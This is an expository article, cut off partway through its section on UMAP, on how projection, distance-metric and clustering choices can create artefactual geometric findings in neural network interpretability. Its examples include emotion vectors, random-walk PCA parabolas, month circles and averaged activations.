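# How choices of projection, distance metric and clustering can manufacture interpretability findings

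## What is a geometric finding about a neural network, and how can the analysis create one?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does between its input and its output. The network represents information as long lists of numbers. Each list can be treated as a point in space, so researchers often describe networks geometrically. A geometric finding is a claim about the distances, angles, axes, curves or groups that these points form. For example, researchers report that the points for fear words lie far from the points for joy words along one axis, or that a French sentence lies close to its English translation.

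These points lie in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so nobody can look at them directly. Every geometric finding therefore comes from a series of processing steps, most of which have settings. Some settings produce a striking pattern from data that contain none, and others change what a real pattern seems to mean. This matters because researchers now use such patterns in arguments about whether AI systems are safe.

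### Activations, layers and directions

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector, in a table. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design used by today's large language models, each layer takes the vector at every token position, computes an update that can depend on other tokens, and adds the update to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector computed at one layer for one input or token.

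The number of dimensions, d, is usually fixed for a given model. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, and 12,288 for GPT-3. Mistral 7B has 32 layers, so a 100-token story produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers.

A direction is a vector, in the same space, that researchers take to represent a concept such as truth or refusal. One common way to compute it is to average the activations on texts that express the concept and subtract the average over other texts. To compare two vectors u and v, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths: cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions,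 regardless of their lengths.

### One analysis from start to finish

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They prompted the model to write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, with twelve stories for each of 171 emotion words on each of 100 topics. The vectors derived from these stories describe emotion as a language model portrays it in fiction, and a corpus of diaries or court transcripts might give different ones.

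They then recorded the residual stream while the model processed the stories. This gave one activation vector per token, but comparing stories requires one vector per story, so they averaged over all tokens from the 50th onward, reasoning that the emotion should be apparent by then. They could instead have pooled by taking the largest value of each coordinate, or used only the last token. Next they averaged the story vectors for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions. This centring removes what all the stories share and keeps what sets one emotion apart. Some researchers then rescale the coordinates to equal variance. Sofroniew and colleagues instead ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the directions along which those activations varied most, and removed enough of them from the emotion vectors to account for 50 percent of the neutral variance, a threshold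 they chose by judgement.

They showed most results for a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. They measured similarity by cosine, which ignores differences in vector length that Euclidean distance would register. They grouped the vectors with k-means, which divides points into a number of groups, k, chosen by the user. They tried several values and presented k = 10. They plotted the vectors with UMAP, a nonlinear projection designed to keep near neighbours close, and PCA, a linear projection onto the directions of greatest variance. The first PCA axis ran from fear to joy. On 45 of the words, it correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness, and the second axis correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal (intensity).

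After making these choices, Sofroniew and colleagues reported that the emotion vectors have an organisation "reminiscent of the intuitive structure of human emotions". The wording was also a choice, since they could have described the same results with the much stronger claim that the model organises emotions as people do. They treated the geometry as a sanity check and based their main claims on interventions, in which they changed activations and observed the resulting changes in the model's behaviour.

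Some of these choices barely affect the results. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) extracted emotion vectors from one model with two software libraries and found an average cosine similarity of 0.999998 between the two sets. The choice of pooling method sometimes matters. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) found that averaging and taking the maximum gave consistent results for colour descriptions, while using only the last token gave unstable ones.

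Other choices in the analysis can change the result far more than switching models does. Jeong varied eight settings, including the number of prompts, the layer and the token position, while still extracting emotion vectors from text that the model generated. For each set-up, Jeong tabulated the similarity of every pair of emotions, then correlated the tables. The correlation was close to zero, at 0.02 in Mistral 7B and 0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B. (Jeong's descriptions of one set-up conflict over numerical precision, so the eight settings may not explain the whole difference.) With one pipeline held fixed, five different model families correlated with each other at 0.74 to 0.92.

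### Three ways for a finding to go wrong

An analysis can make a pattern out of structureless data. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, built "sequences" of random vectors in 4096 dimensions, with no model and no text. Every vector was the sum of one fixed vector μ, of length 10, and fresh random noise with standard deviation σ = 1 in each coordinate. They averaged each sequence and took cosines between the averages. Averaging n vectors leaves μ intact and shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so longer sequences end up closer to μ and hence closer to each other. For sequences of lengths m and n the expected cosine is roughly

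1 / √[(1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)], where ρ = σ²d / ‖μ‖².

Here ρ is about 41. Two sequences of 100 vectors have a cosine near 0.71, and lengthening one to 333 vectors raises the cosine to 0.79. A researcher who saw this increase in a real model might conclude that the longer text was closer in meaning. From here on, "artefact" means any pattern that the analysis would also return if the claimed structure were absent.

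A pattern can also be in the data but depend on an arbitrary choice. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the emotion analysis on Google's Gemma 2 27B with every setting that Sofroniew and colleagues had disclosed. The second PCA axis again correlated with human arousal ratings, at 0.67, but only when Hollowell computed the axes from all 171 emotion words. When Hollowell used just the 45 words that have human ratings, the arousal pattern moved off the second axis, while the pleasantness axis remained stable. Nothing about emotion makes 171 words the right number, and Hollowell did not count arousal as replicated.

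Changing the measure can even reverse a conclusion. Mitra and Kumar used 164 programming problems with solutions in four languages to test whether the model CodeLlama-7B represents the other languages as close to Python, as earlier work had reported. When they averaged the activations and compared them by cosine, the ratio of sequence lengths alone explained 72 percent of the variation in closeness to Python. When they switched to centred kernel alignment, which compares whole tables of token activations without averaging them first, the coefficient for length went from +0.86 to −0.37, and Python changed from a hub into an outlier. The result therefore depends on the measure, although their explanation for the direction of the length effect is shaky. They say that Python's short token sequences inflate its similarity, but in their own formula short sequences lower the cosine.

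The hardest case is a pattern that is real and survives changes of method, but still does not show what the researcher claims about the network's computation. Hollowell tested for this by running the emotion analysis on Gemma's static embeddings, the lookup table used before the first layer. "Afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine of 0.96 there, against 0.99 at the layer used for the main analysis. The first axis correlated with human pleasantness ratings at 0.48, against 0.72. The stories were supposed to avoid naming their emotion, and none of the 300 that Hollowell checked named it, so the other words in them carried this much of the pattern. Much of the geometry therefore reflects which words occur in which stories, and it would be a mistake to cite it as proof that the layers work out what a character feels. The layers do seem to add something for arousal, where the correlation rises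 from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67 later on.

Sofroniew and colleagues had anticipated that a simple embedding model might show similar structure. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a more general reason. It traces stable, interpretable shapes in both word embeddings and transformers to symmetries in how often pairs of words occur near each other in text.

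### What randomness looks like in 4096 dimensions

To recognize a pattern that the analysis created, one needs to know what data without structure looks like in high dimensions, and intuition from two or three dimensions is unreliable there.

In a plane, every angle between two random vectors with no preferred direction is equally likely, but in many dimensions the angle is almost always close to 90 degrees. If we scale the second vector to length 1 and rotate the space so that the first lies along the first axis, the cosine of the angle is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/d, so the cosine has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the full distribution and a standard deviation of 0.036 for d = 768.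 For d = 4096 the standard deviation is 1/64, or 0.016, and 99.7 percent of random pairs meet at between 87 and 93 degrees.

Two concept directions at nearly a right angle need no explanation, because unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular. Even a cosine of 0.1 can be significant, since in a space with more than 3,600 dimensions it is over six standard deviations from zero, the average for random directions.

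Real activations, however, do not spread evenly over all directions. Luisto computed the cosines between all pairs of input embeddings in several models, and the average was 0.27 in GPT-2 and 0.53 in DistilBERT, where the random calculation gives zero. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) found the predicted variance of 1/d in embeddings after whitening, a transformation that equalises the variance in every direction and removes correlations. Embeddings that are only centred should show a larger variance, and the inverse of that variance gives an effective number of dimensions. A standard deviation of 0.05, for example, corresponds to 400 dimensions, however many coordinates the vectors have. The smallest standard deviation to expect by chance at that size is therefore 0.016, and judging real activations against it will make too many cosines look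 significant.

Distances between random points also vary less, relative to their average, as the number of dimensions d grows. If two points have coordinates drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, each coordinate of their difference has variance 2, so the squared distance averages 2d and the distance is about √(2d), or 90.5 at d = 4096. The standard deviation of the distance stays near 1 as d grows. The relative spread is therefore about 1/√(2d), or 1.1 percent at d = 4096, compared with 52 percent for random points in a plane. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) shows the same decline for uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data after standardisation.

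At most three points in a plane can be equally far from one another, so a two-dimensional picture of several hundred nearly equidistant points has to show differences in distance that the data lack. Neighbours in high dimensions can still be meaningful. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) works through cases in which the contrast between the nearest and farthest points vanishes, but the point nearest to a noisy point is still very probably its true neighbour.

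### Null models and the dead salmon

Random vectors are the simplest example of a null model, a comparison case built to lack the claimed structure. The researcher runs the same analysis on the null model, and if the pattern appears there too, it is not evidence for the claim. Other null models keep more of the original data. For example, the researcher can shuffle the labels or replace the trained network with one whose weights are random.

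The best-known demonstration comes from neuroscience. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, called voxels, and the standard analysis tests each one separately. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed a threshold of p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. About eight would be expected to pass by chance. Once Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a far looser threshold. In the later journal article, they found that about a quarter of the 260 relevant studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had reported results without such a correction. The salmon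 study won an Ig Nobel prize, and a writer on Scientific American's blog network credited it with changing how the field thinks about corrections.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the analogy to neural networks, with an untrained language model in place of the fish. The analogy is imperfect in one important respect. A standard correction for the number of tests eliminated the salmon's apparent brain activity, but some effects in networks are large compared with chance and still typical of a randomised network. That correction doesn't help with these effects, so the researcher needs a null model that removes the property thought to produce them.

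In Hollowell's work on Gemma, 5,000 random reassignments of the human ratings to the emotion words never produced a correlation with pleasantness as high as the observed 0.72, which rules out a lucky match. But a correlation of 0.48 was already available before the first layer ran. The shuffles could not detect this, because it required a comparison that removed the layers while leaving the ratings unshuffled.

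## Which curves in a PCA plot come from the method, and which from the model?

Projecting unordered random vectors into two dimensions produces a shapeless cloud, but if each vector is a small change from the last, the projection is a smooth curve. Interpretability researchers often plot ordered things, such as a network's training checkpoints (saved copies), the months, or the years of a century, and often find smooth curves. Some of these curves show only that neighbours in the order are similar.

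### How PCA works

Suppose we record n activations of d numbers each, stack them as the rows of a matrix, and subtract each column's mean to get X. The covariance matrix C = XᵀX/n has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. The variance of the data along any direction v of length 1 is vᵀCv. An eigenvector of C is a vector that C stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The first principal component is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. It is the direction of greatest variance, and its eigenvalue equals that variance. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The share of the variance a component explains is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The usual PCA plot shows each activation's coordinates along the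 first two components.

We can also get this plot from the n × n table XXᵀ, which holds the inner product of every pair of centred activations. This table has the same nonzero eigenvalues as XᵀX. If u is its k-th unit eigenvector and μ is the corresponding eigenvalue, the entries of √μ·u are the coordinates of the n activations along component k. A PCA plot therefore depends only on these inner products, or equivalently on the distances between the points. Two data sets with the same distances give the same plot, even if different processes produced them.

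Data sets with different shapes can also have identical principal components. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) shows three such data sets: a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussians, and the outline of a dinosaur. PCA captures all the structure in the first but misses what matters in the other two. Because PCA depends only on variance, one coordinate with huge values can also dominate the first component. Cosine similarity has the same problem.

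### A random walk gives a parabola

A natural null model for ordered data is a random walk, in which each point equals the previous point plus a new random step. *The purposeful drunkard*, a blog post about over-reading such data, calls it the "null hypothesis" for any time series with memory. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) derived the effect of PCA on a random walk in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. The derivation takes only a few steps of algebra.

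Suppose the walk starts at the origin and its steps are independent random vectors with mean zero and average squared length 1. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, the steps are almost perpendicular. The positions after s steps and after t steps share their first min(s, t) steps, and the remaining steps add almost nothing to their inner product. So the inner product is about min(s, t), and the squared distance between the positions is about |s − t|. These distances are nearly the same for every such walk, whatever directions its steps took.

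The components come from the eigenvectors of this table after centring. Its inverse is easier to handle. Apart from one corner, the inverse has 2 on the diagonal, −1 on either side of it and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying a sequence f by it gives 2f(t) − f(t−1) − f(t+1). If f(t) = cos(ωt), the result is 2(1 − cos ω)·cos(ωt), which is the same cosine times a constant, so cosines are eigenvectors. The centring and the two ends of the walk restrict the frequencies to ω = πk/n, where n is the number of steps and k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The table's own eigenvalues are the reciprocals of these constants:

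μₖ = 1 / (2[1 − cos(πk/n)]) ≈ n² / (π²k²), for k much smaller than n.

The diagonal of the centred table adds up to (n² − 1)/6, or about n²/6, which is the total to divide by. Component k therefore explains a share of

6 / (π²k²)

of the variance. That is 61 percent for the first component, 15 percent for the second and 7 percent for the third. The first twelve explain 95 percent. A walk of 1,000 steps spreads over 1,000 dimensions, yet a researcher who saw these numbers might well report that it has only a few. A high share of explained variance is therefore weak evidence that an ordered process is low-dimensional.

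At time t, the walk's coordinate is proportional to cos(πt/n) on the first component and to cos(2πt/n) on the second. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting one against the other gives a parabola, with its turning point halfway through the walk. The first component against the third gives an S-shaped curve, and the second against the third gives a loop that crosses itself. All three are Lissajous curves, which have a sinusoid on each axis.

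In the full space, the walk keeps moving away from its origin, even though the parabola makes it look as if it turned back halfway. After 1,000 steps, the second coordinate has returned to its starting value, but the walk is about 31.6 step lengths from its origin, farther than at any earlier time.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the projections matched the formula closely. Any step distribution with mean zero and finite covariance gives the same shape, even if the steps are not Gaussian or the noise is stronger in some directions, provided that the noise spans many more dimensions than the walk has steps. Adding momentum, so that each step partly continues the last, gives the same shares of variance in a long walk. If the walk has a constant drift, the first component picks up the direction of the drift and the others still behave like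 those of a random walk.

### Comparison with real training runs

In 2016, Lorch proposed applying PCA to neural network training. Each checkpoint becomes one point, whose coordinates are the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). According to *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, a personal blog post, the plots contained oscillations that were hard to explain, including Lissajous curves.

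Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared their formula with two training runs. In the first, they trained ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, for 150,000 steps. PCA on that many parameters was infeasible, so they first randomly projected them into 30,000 dimensions. In the middle of training, the plots looked almost identical to those of a random walk. The variances also followed the random-walk pattern, except that the first component explained more variance than it would in a random walk, especially near the end of training. In the second run, they trained a simple linear model, and the variances looked more like those of a random walk with a pull towards a central point.

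ResNet's training was not random, since the network reached 71 percent accuracy on unseen images. But the plot looks nearly the same for a learning process as for a random walk. The null model reproduces every feature here except the excess on the first component. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein take that excess as a sign that the network kept moving in a consistent direction over long stretches of training.

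### Phantom oscillations and genetic maps

PCA can produce wave-shaped components from data that do not oscillate, even without random steps. The neuroscientist Shinn called these "phantom oscillations" in 2023. Dyer and Kording explain that they arise when signals are smooth in time or space, or when similar signals are shifted relative to one another.

Smooth data produce wave-shaped components for much the same reason a random walk does. When the similarity between two moments depends mainly on the interval between them and fades as that interval grows, the eigenvectors of the similarity table are close to sines and cosines. Shifts in timing can also produce a wave. Suppose every recording contains a single bump f(t), a little earlier in some and later in others. For a small delay δ, f(t − δ) ≈ f(t) − δf′(t), so subtracting the average recording leaves mostly a multiple of the slope f′.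 The slope is first positive and then negative, so the first component looks like one full cycle of a wave, although each recording contains only one bump.

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) lists the typical signs of phantom oscillations: each principal component is a wave with its own frequency, and the slower waves explain more variance.

The same problem arose much earlier in population genetics. From 1978, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues used PCA to map human genetic variation across continents, and they interpreted the gradients and waves on the maps as traces of particular migrations. In 2008 two geneticists found that these patterns resemble the sinusoids that PCA generally produces from spatial data. The proposed migrations may still have happened, but a wave on the map doesn't establish one, because gradual genetic change with distance would also produce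 it.

### Can a turning point still mark a stage of training?

Researchers in developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms in a network during training, rely on PCA of training runs. They know about the Lissajous problem, but argue that a curve that looks like an artefact can still have meaningful turning points.

The best evidence comes from *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), in which Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of 16 number problems. In each sequence, one hidden linear rule relates every input x to its answer y, with some noise, and the network must predict each y from the earlier examples. The rules come from a fixed set of M. A network can solve the task with ridge regression, a general method that works for any linear rule, or memorise the M rules and work out which one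 applies. Memorising gives better predictions on the training rules and worse ones on new rules.

Carroll and colleagues recorded each network's predictions on 512 fixed sequences at 2,203 checkpoints and ran PCA on all the networks together. The first two components explained 27.5 percent of the variance. When M was small, the networks' paths led straight to memorising. When M was between 16 and 128, they first bent towards ridge regression and then turned away towards memorising. The turn on the second component came when the network's error on new rules was lowest, as one would expect if the network was then shifting away from the general method. This happened after about 2,600 of the 150,000 training steps for M = 16, and after about 14,700 for M = 128.

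They say that such turning points may not reflect anything meaningful, and that they trust theirs only because the error on new rules is consistent with them. This seems right. They could also write down both solutions exactly and plot them in the same plane as the networks, which researchers can rarely do with a large language model. Even so, the curves came out fairly different when they used only evenly spaced checkpoints instead of their mixture of even and logarithmic spacing.

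Some researchers conjecture more generally that when training proceeds in stages, the first component tracks progress rather than the number of steps, and the second component turns near the midpoint of that progress. So far, a partial proof and observations in a few systems support this. A turning point is a reasonable place to look for a change in the network, but confirming the change requires an independent measurement.

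### Circles of months and curves of years

Activations for ordered concepts also form curves. In several language models, the twelve months lie roughly on a circle in calendar order, and historical years lie along an open curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al.) derives both shapes from how often words occur near each other.

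Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur together within a short window of text, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their individual frequencies. Define

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)].

The table's entry for words i and j is positive when they occur together more often than chance would predict, and is close to log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ). Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that simple word-embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word, approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of this table. If the vectors have enough dimensions and the table has no negative eigenvalues, the inner product of two word vectors equals the table's entry for that pair. So a table of inner products again determines the PCA plot.

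Now suppose the entry for two months depends only on how many months lie between them. January and February then have the same entry as November and December, and each row of the 12 × 12 table is the previous row shifted by one place. Sines and cosines are the eigenvectors of every such table. Because the starting month makes no difference, the sine and cosine of the same frequency have equal eigenvalues. The first such pair gives month m the coordinates cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), which place the months on a circle. The next pair completes two cycles a year, and adding one of its axes as a third dimension bends the circle into the saddle shape that researchers compare to a Pringle.

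Years do not wrap around, and in Wikipedia the co-occurrence of two years falls off roughly as exp(−Δ/σ), where Δ is the gap between them and σ sets the rate. Karkada and colleagues show that the components are again sinusoids, with an amplitude for frequency k proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²k²). The slow waves are therefore the largest, and they give the open curve in two dimensions. The faster, smaller waves appear in three-dimensional views as what researchers call ripples. If σ is large compared with the range of years, exp(−Δ/σ) is nearly 1 − Δ/σ, so the squared distance between two years grows in proportion to the gap between them, as it does in the random walk. In that limit, the years and the random walk therefore have the same PCA curve.

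Karkada and colleagues tested these predictions on word embeddings they trained on Wikipedia and on activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They estimated the parameters of the fall-off from the co-occurrence counts and used them to predict the curves. In the word embeddings, the predictions matched the relative sizes and frequencies of the waves, but usually not their overall scale. They also predicted the components for the 48 contiguous US states by assuming that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between states, and found similar slow waves across the map in both embeddings and language models.

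Some results don't fit the general pattern. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has many articles. Gemma gives similar activations to 1735, 1835 and 1935 because it processes years digit by digit. For the US states, its first principal component separated two-token names, such as New York, from one-token names, and Karkada and colleagues left that component out of their figure. They also excluded "May" when computing the axes for the word embeddings, because it is a common verb as well as a month. These decisions are sensible, but a reader who saw only the figure would think the geometry was tidier than it is.

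In their most surprising test, they removed the information about which months tend to occur together, and the circle remained. The abstract describes removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but in the experiment they edited the co-occurrence table, setting every month-to-month entry to the value expected by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, from a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still put the months on a circle in the right order. The order came from the rest of the vocabulary, which includes seasonal words such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach", which does the opposite. The twelve months plus ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the months plus the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

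The eigenvalues for the seasonal pattern grow with the number of words that vary with the season. There are hundreds of these words, so changing the 144 entries for pairs of months barely affects the eigenvalues. The circle is therefore a stable fact about language, and it would be hard to remove from a model by filtering a few sentences from its training data.

Whether the circle is an artefact depends on the claim. It is not an artefact if the claim is that the model places months by their distance in the calendar, because a model without that arrangement would not give a circle in the right order. But the plot does not support the claim that the model built a circle in order to calculate with dates, because word2vec gives the same plot and has no machinery for such calculations.

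The theory also explains why a linear map can recover a year or a latitude from activations. A few slow sine waves, added in the right proportions, approximate a straight line, so the calendar year is easy to read off from the same components. Recovering it is therefore not independent evidence that the model has a special timeline.

### Other symmetries

The months show one symmetry, a shift around the calendar. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to much more general symmetries. If the co-occurrence table stays the same when a group of transformations rearranges the words, the theory gives the word vectors as combinations of that group's basic patterns, known as irreducible representations. For shifts around a circle, these patterns are sines and cosines.

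Their musical example has a richer symmetry. Transposition moves a chord up or down the scale, and inversion mirrors it, exchanging major and minor. Together they connect all 24 major and minor triads. Storan and colleagues counted which chords occur near each other in 371 Bach chorales, and a table with perfect symmetry accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the counts. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords, and the embeddings matched the predicted positions with an average cosine of 0.98. For ChordBERT, a masked language model for chords, the average cosine was 0.91. That test is weaker because the predicted positions were based on similarities between the model's own activations rather than on Bach's counts.

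For stars and other celestial objects, the relevant symmetry is rotation in three dimensions. Two other researchers had reported that language models place these objects on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations and found spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere, in order from slow to fast in five of seven models. Embeddings from four public-domain astronomy books placed the objects near their true positions, with an average cosine of 0.55. The books were chosen because they are star guides, so this result shows that suitable text can produce the sphere but leaves open whether ordinary text does.

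Storan and colleagues also repeated the analysis of the months and compared the result with a null model in which they shuffled the labels. The months' positions on the first four components matched the theory with an average cosine of 0.96. With shuffled labels, the average was still 0.35, because they rotate the data to fit the prediction before measuring the match, so even a wrong order can fit to some extent. The real result is far above that level, but a cosine of 0.4 from the same procedure would be very weak evidence for the theory.

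### Does the model compute with the shape?

A shape that comes from word statistics can still play a part in a computation, because later layers may use it. Karkada and colleagues think models do use such shapes, and cite two papers in particular. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) studied circles of weekdays and months, using questions such as which month comes five months after November. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines of text. They found that the model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve, and that attention heads, which move information between tokens, twist and align such curves to compute how much room is left on the line.

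Both groups supported their accounts with interventions. Co-occurrence statistics explain why the activation for March lies between those for February and April, but not why the model's answer should change when a researcher moves an activation along the curve. If the answer changes as predicted, the model uses the position, even though the circle originates in language statistics.

An intervention of this kind may still not show whether the model uses the curve's round shape. Suppose a researcher replaces the activation for March with the one for June, and the answer moves by three months. This would also happen if later layers treated the twelve points as unrelated codes and looked up the answer for each. To test the shape, the researcher would need a further intervention, such as placing an activation between two months or stretching the curve while keeping its points in order.

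Kitouni and colleagues trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as the binding energy that holds a nucleus together, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The learned vectors for these numbers formed a helix when projected onto the first three principal components. Because phantom oscillations could look similar, Kitouni and colleagues asked whether the components were meaningful.

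Their first argument is that a network keeps most of its accuracy when it uses only a few leading components. This shows that the components carry information the network needs, but phantom oscillations would also pass the test, because they too contain most of the variance in smoothly ordered data. Their second, stronger argument is that the vectors for even and odd proton numbers separate. Smoothness cannot explain this, because it makes neighbouring numbers similar. They then fitted a helix to the most helix-like part of the projection and changed its parameters. Lengthening the helix shifted the predicted energies by a constant, and widening it sharpened the downward arcs in the predictions. They liken these changes to two terms in a standard nuclear physics formula. They chose the part to fit by eye, but the predictions do respond to the helix's shape and not only to the order of the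 points.

### A clean line of averages can hide scattered activations

Many of these plots show one point per class, and each point is the average of many activations. For example, a researcher may average the activations at all tokens where a line has reached 20 characters, do the same for 21 characters and so on, then run PCA on the averages. The resulting curve describes the averages, and single activations may lie far from it.

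Averaging activations within each class can greatly increase the share of variance that comes from differences between classes. For example, differences between the class averages might account for 1 percent of the variance of single activations, and scatter within each class for the other 99 percent. Averaging 400 independent activations per class divides the scatter by 400, to about 0.25 percent of the original variance, and leaves the differences between classes at 1 percent. Those differences now make up about 80 percent of the variance in the plot, although the network and the scatter of its single activations haven't changed.

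An average can also lie where there are no activations. If the tokens of one class form two separate groups, the class mean falls in the gap between them. Twelve averages also span at most eleven dimensions, however many the activations fill, so the averages are simpler than the data even before PCA is applied.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for curves like those of Gurnee and colleagues in three open models, using quantities such as bracket nesting depth and the column of a table. For bracket depth, one component explained over 90 percent of the variance among the class averages in the middle and later layers. Bassi and Tomar note that this result is necessary but not sufficient for individual tokens to lie near a line.

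Other results from Bassi and Tomar suggest caution about the bracket line. A linear probe trained to read depth from single activations reached at least 99 percent accuracy on its training tokens but only 53 to 57 percent on new ones, where chance is about 9 percent. Single activations therefore contain information about depth, but far less reliably than the line of averages suggests. In the smallest model, the average for depth 0 points in its own direction, while those for depths 2 to 10 are nearly parallel. Bassi and Tomar interpret this as a one-dimensional curve with one outlier, but one distant outlier among eleven averages can by itself produce a first component that explains most of the variance, even if the other ten are in no order.

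They also swapped the part of an activation that lies along the top three components with that of a token from another class. In every case, this reduced probe accuracy at least 28 times as much as swapping random directions did. This confirms that the subspace holds the information the probe uses. They note that the experiment does not test whether the model's output depends on the subspace.

The emotion geometry of Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the same limitation, since each of its 171 points is an average over 1,200 stories. The axis from fear to joy orders these averages well, but that doesn't show how closely a single story follows it. A simple test is to compute the axes from the averages, plot individual activations that weren't used to compute them, and report how much of the variance in those activations the axes explain.

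## Do the clusters in a t-SNE or UMAP map exist in the original activations?

PCA selects directions only by variance, so a PCA plot can fail to show real groups. t-SNE and UMAP instead arrange the points in a plane so that each stays close to its near neighbours in the original space, which often produces separate clusters. Researchers tend to interpret these clusters as categories that the network distinguishes.

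An island in a t-SNE or UMAP map is fairly good evidence that its points are mostly nearer to each other than to other points in the original activations, but poor evidence that a wide gap separates them from everything else.

### How t-SNE draws a map

Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. It first converts the distances from each point i to all the others into affinities:

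p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²), where k runs over every point except i.

Each point's affinities add up to 1, and σᵢ controls how fast they fall with distance. The user chooses the perplexity, ρ, and the program finds the σᵢ at which the entropy of point i's affinities equals log₂ρ. A point that divided its affinity equally among 30 others would have an entropy of log₂30, so a perplexity of 30 gives each point roughly 30 effective neighbours. Points in sparse regions get a large σᵢ and points in dense regions a small one, so the map loses most of the information about density. The program then combines i's affinity for j and j's affinity for i into one affinity for the pair, Pᵢⱼ = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n, where n is the number of points.

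For positions y in the plane, t-SNE uses a different formula:

Qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹, where the sum covers all pairs.

This function has a heavy tail, meaning it falls slowly at large distances. A plane has too little room to keep many moderately distant points at their proper distances, and the heavy tail lets t-SNE spread them out. A Gaussian of width 1 falls to 1 percent of its maximum at a distance of about 3, while the heavy-tailed function falls to that level at about 10. This stretching already widens the gaps between groups.

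The program then looks for positions that minimise the loss Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ/Qᵢⱼ). Placing two close neighbours far apart adds a lot to the loss, because their P is large. The program starts from an initial layout and moves the points step by step, pulling a pair together if P is greater than Q and pushing it apart if Q is greater. During an early phase it inflates P, so attraction dominates and neighbours gather into clusters. The loss has many local minima, so the final arrangement of the clusters depends partly on where the points started.

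### What UMAP does differently

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), published in 2018, first finds each point's k nearest neighbours, 15 by default. The similarity of point i to a neighbour j is exp(−(dᵢⱼ − dᵢ₁)/σᵢ), where dᵢⱼ is the distance between them and dᵢ₁ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. Points outside the k nearest get zero. UMAP chooses σᵢ so that the similarities add up to log₂k, then combines the similarities of i to j and j to i into a single value μᵢⱼ between 0 and 1.

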